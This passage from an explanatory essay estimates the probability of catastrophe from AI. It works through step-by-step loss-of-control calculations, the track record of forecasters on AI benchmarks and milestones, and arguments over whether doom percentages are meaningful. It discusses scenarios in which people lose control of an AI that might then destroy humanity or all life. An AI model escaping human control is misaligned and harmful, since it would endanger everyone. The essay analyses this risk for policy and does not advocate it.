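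The product also leaves out every route that skips a step. A developer without rivals could lose control of an AI, and so could one whose AI improved slowly. To see how much this matters, suppose that:

- premises 1 to 3 are independent and 50 percent likely each, so all three are true with a chance of 12.5 percent;
- people lose control 50 percent of the time if all three are true, and 10 percent of the time otherwise.

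The chance of loss of control is then

0.125 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 15 percent.

More than half of this comes from routes that don't require all of the first three premises. If an out-of-control AI had a 50 percent chance of destroying the living world, the total would be 7.5 percent instead of 3.

The last step makes the largest difference between human extinction and the end of all life. If the chance of losing control is 15 percent, and the chance that this leads to human extinction is Greenblatt's 25 percent, the combined chance is just under 4 percent. None of these surveys includes a comparable figure for all life, but with an illustrative 1 percent in place of the 25, the combined chance would be 0.15 percent. War and engineered disease could add to the chance of human extinction without a loss of control, but they would add almost nothing to the chance that all life dies.

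Splitting an argument into steps can distort the final probability. A cautious person who never gives any step more than 90 percent gets at most 59 percent from five steps and 35 percent from ten, even if the ten steps describe the same events in more detail. Similarly, listing more routes to disaster can push the total up.

*The Economics of p(doom)* builds several scenarios that calculate the chance of disaster from the chances of separate steps. In the scenario it associates with LeCun, the first step has a 50 percent chance and three others have 1 percent each, which puts the overall chance below 0.01 percent. The chances of the steps were chosen to match overall estimates that experts had already given, so they show which beliefs would justify each expert's figure but are not independent evidence for it.

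### How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that already had answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then.

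They expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. There were good forecasters among both the worried and the unworried, so the results don't support settling the argument about extinction by trusting whoever predicted best.

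A different group did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the predictions of 421 people, mostly recruited online and early in their careers. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Some of their median forecasts were:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
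|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They generally predicted test scores better than effects on the world. That is a reason to trust estimates of extinction less, because they depend on what AI does outside tests.

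AI progress has also nearly caught up with a more recent forecast. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

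The detailed conditions in a forecast can make it hard to interpret. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. About a year after the forecast, OpenAI's agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, after working on it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

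Yet the 10 percent forecast for 2027 was, if anything, too high. Under the prize rules, a solution cannot count until at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that he gave 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030. He suspected that the rule had also lowered other people's forecasts for 2030, in which case a low forecast did not necessarily mean a low opinion of AI.

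LEAP's experts think that rapid progress raises the risk, so someone who expected slow progress and then saw fast progress should become more worried. But underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the danger. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, that would be little evidence about whether an AI would want to harm anyone.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

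Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", as Geo News reported. He thinks the situation is still controllable, though he wants governments to regulate AI.

His objection has a sound basis. People can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days given a 10 percent chance of rain. They can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to do the checking. Informed people also give such different estimates that the method seems unreliable. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a project with 22 participants, the worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, which differ by a factor of more than 160.

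Sceptics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors. That could be a reason to distrust figures from company staff, but it doesn't explain the surveys well, since two-thirds of Field's respondents, for instance, were academics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a further complaint, that speculation about the far future distracts people from the discrimination and loss of privacy that AI already causes. This is a reason to spend attention elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are wrong.

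Defenders reply that decisions need estimates, even poor ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody knows the objective probability of doom, but calls experts' subjective estimates important for setting priorities and policy. A government that lets the race continue is acting as though the risk were small enough to accept, even if nobody has put a number on it.

How exact the estimate has to be depends on the decision. By the crude count of lives in the discussion of slowing down, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Two people who put that chance at 10 percent and 50 percent could both easily support the delay, so they have little need to settle which of them is right. For someone who puts it at 0.12 percent, even removing the whole risk would not be enough to justify the delay.
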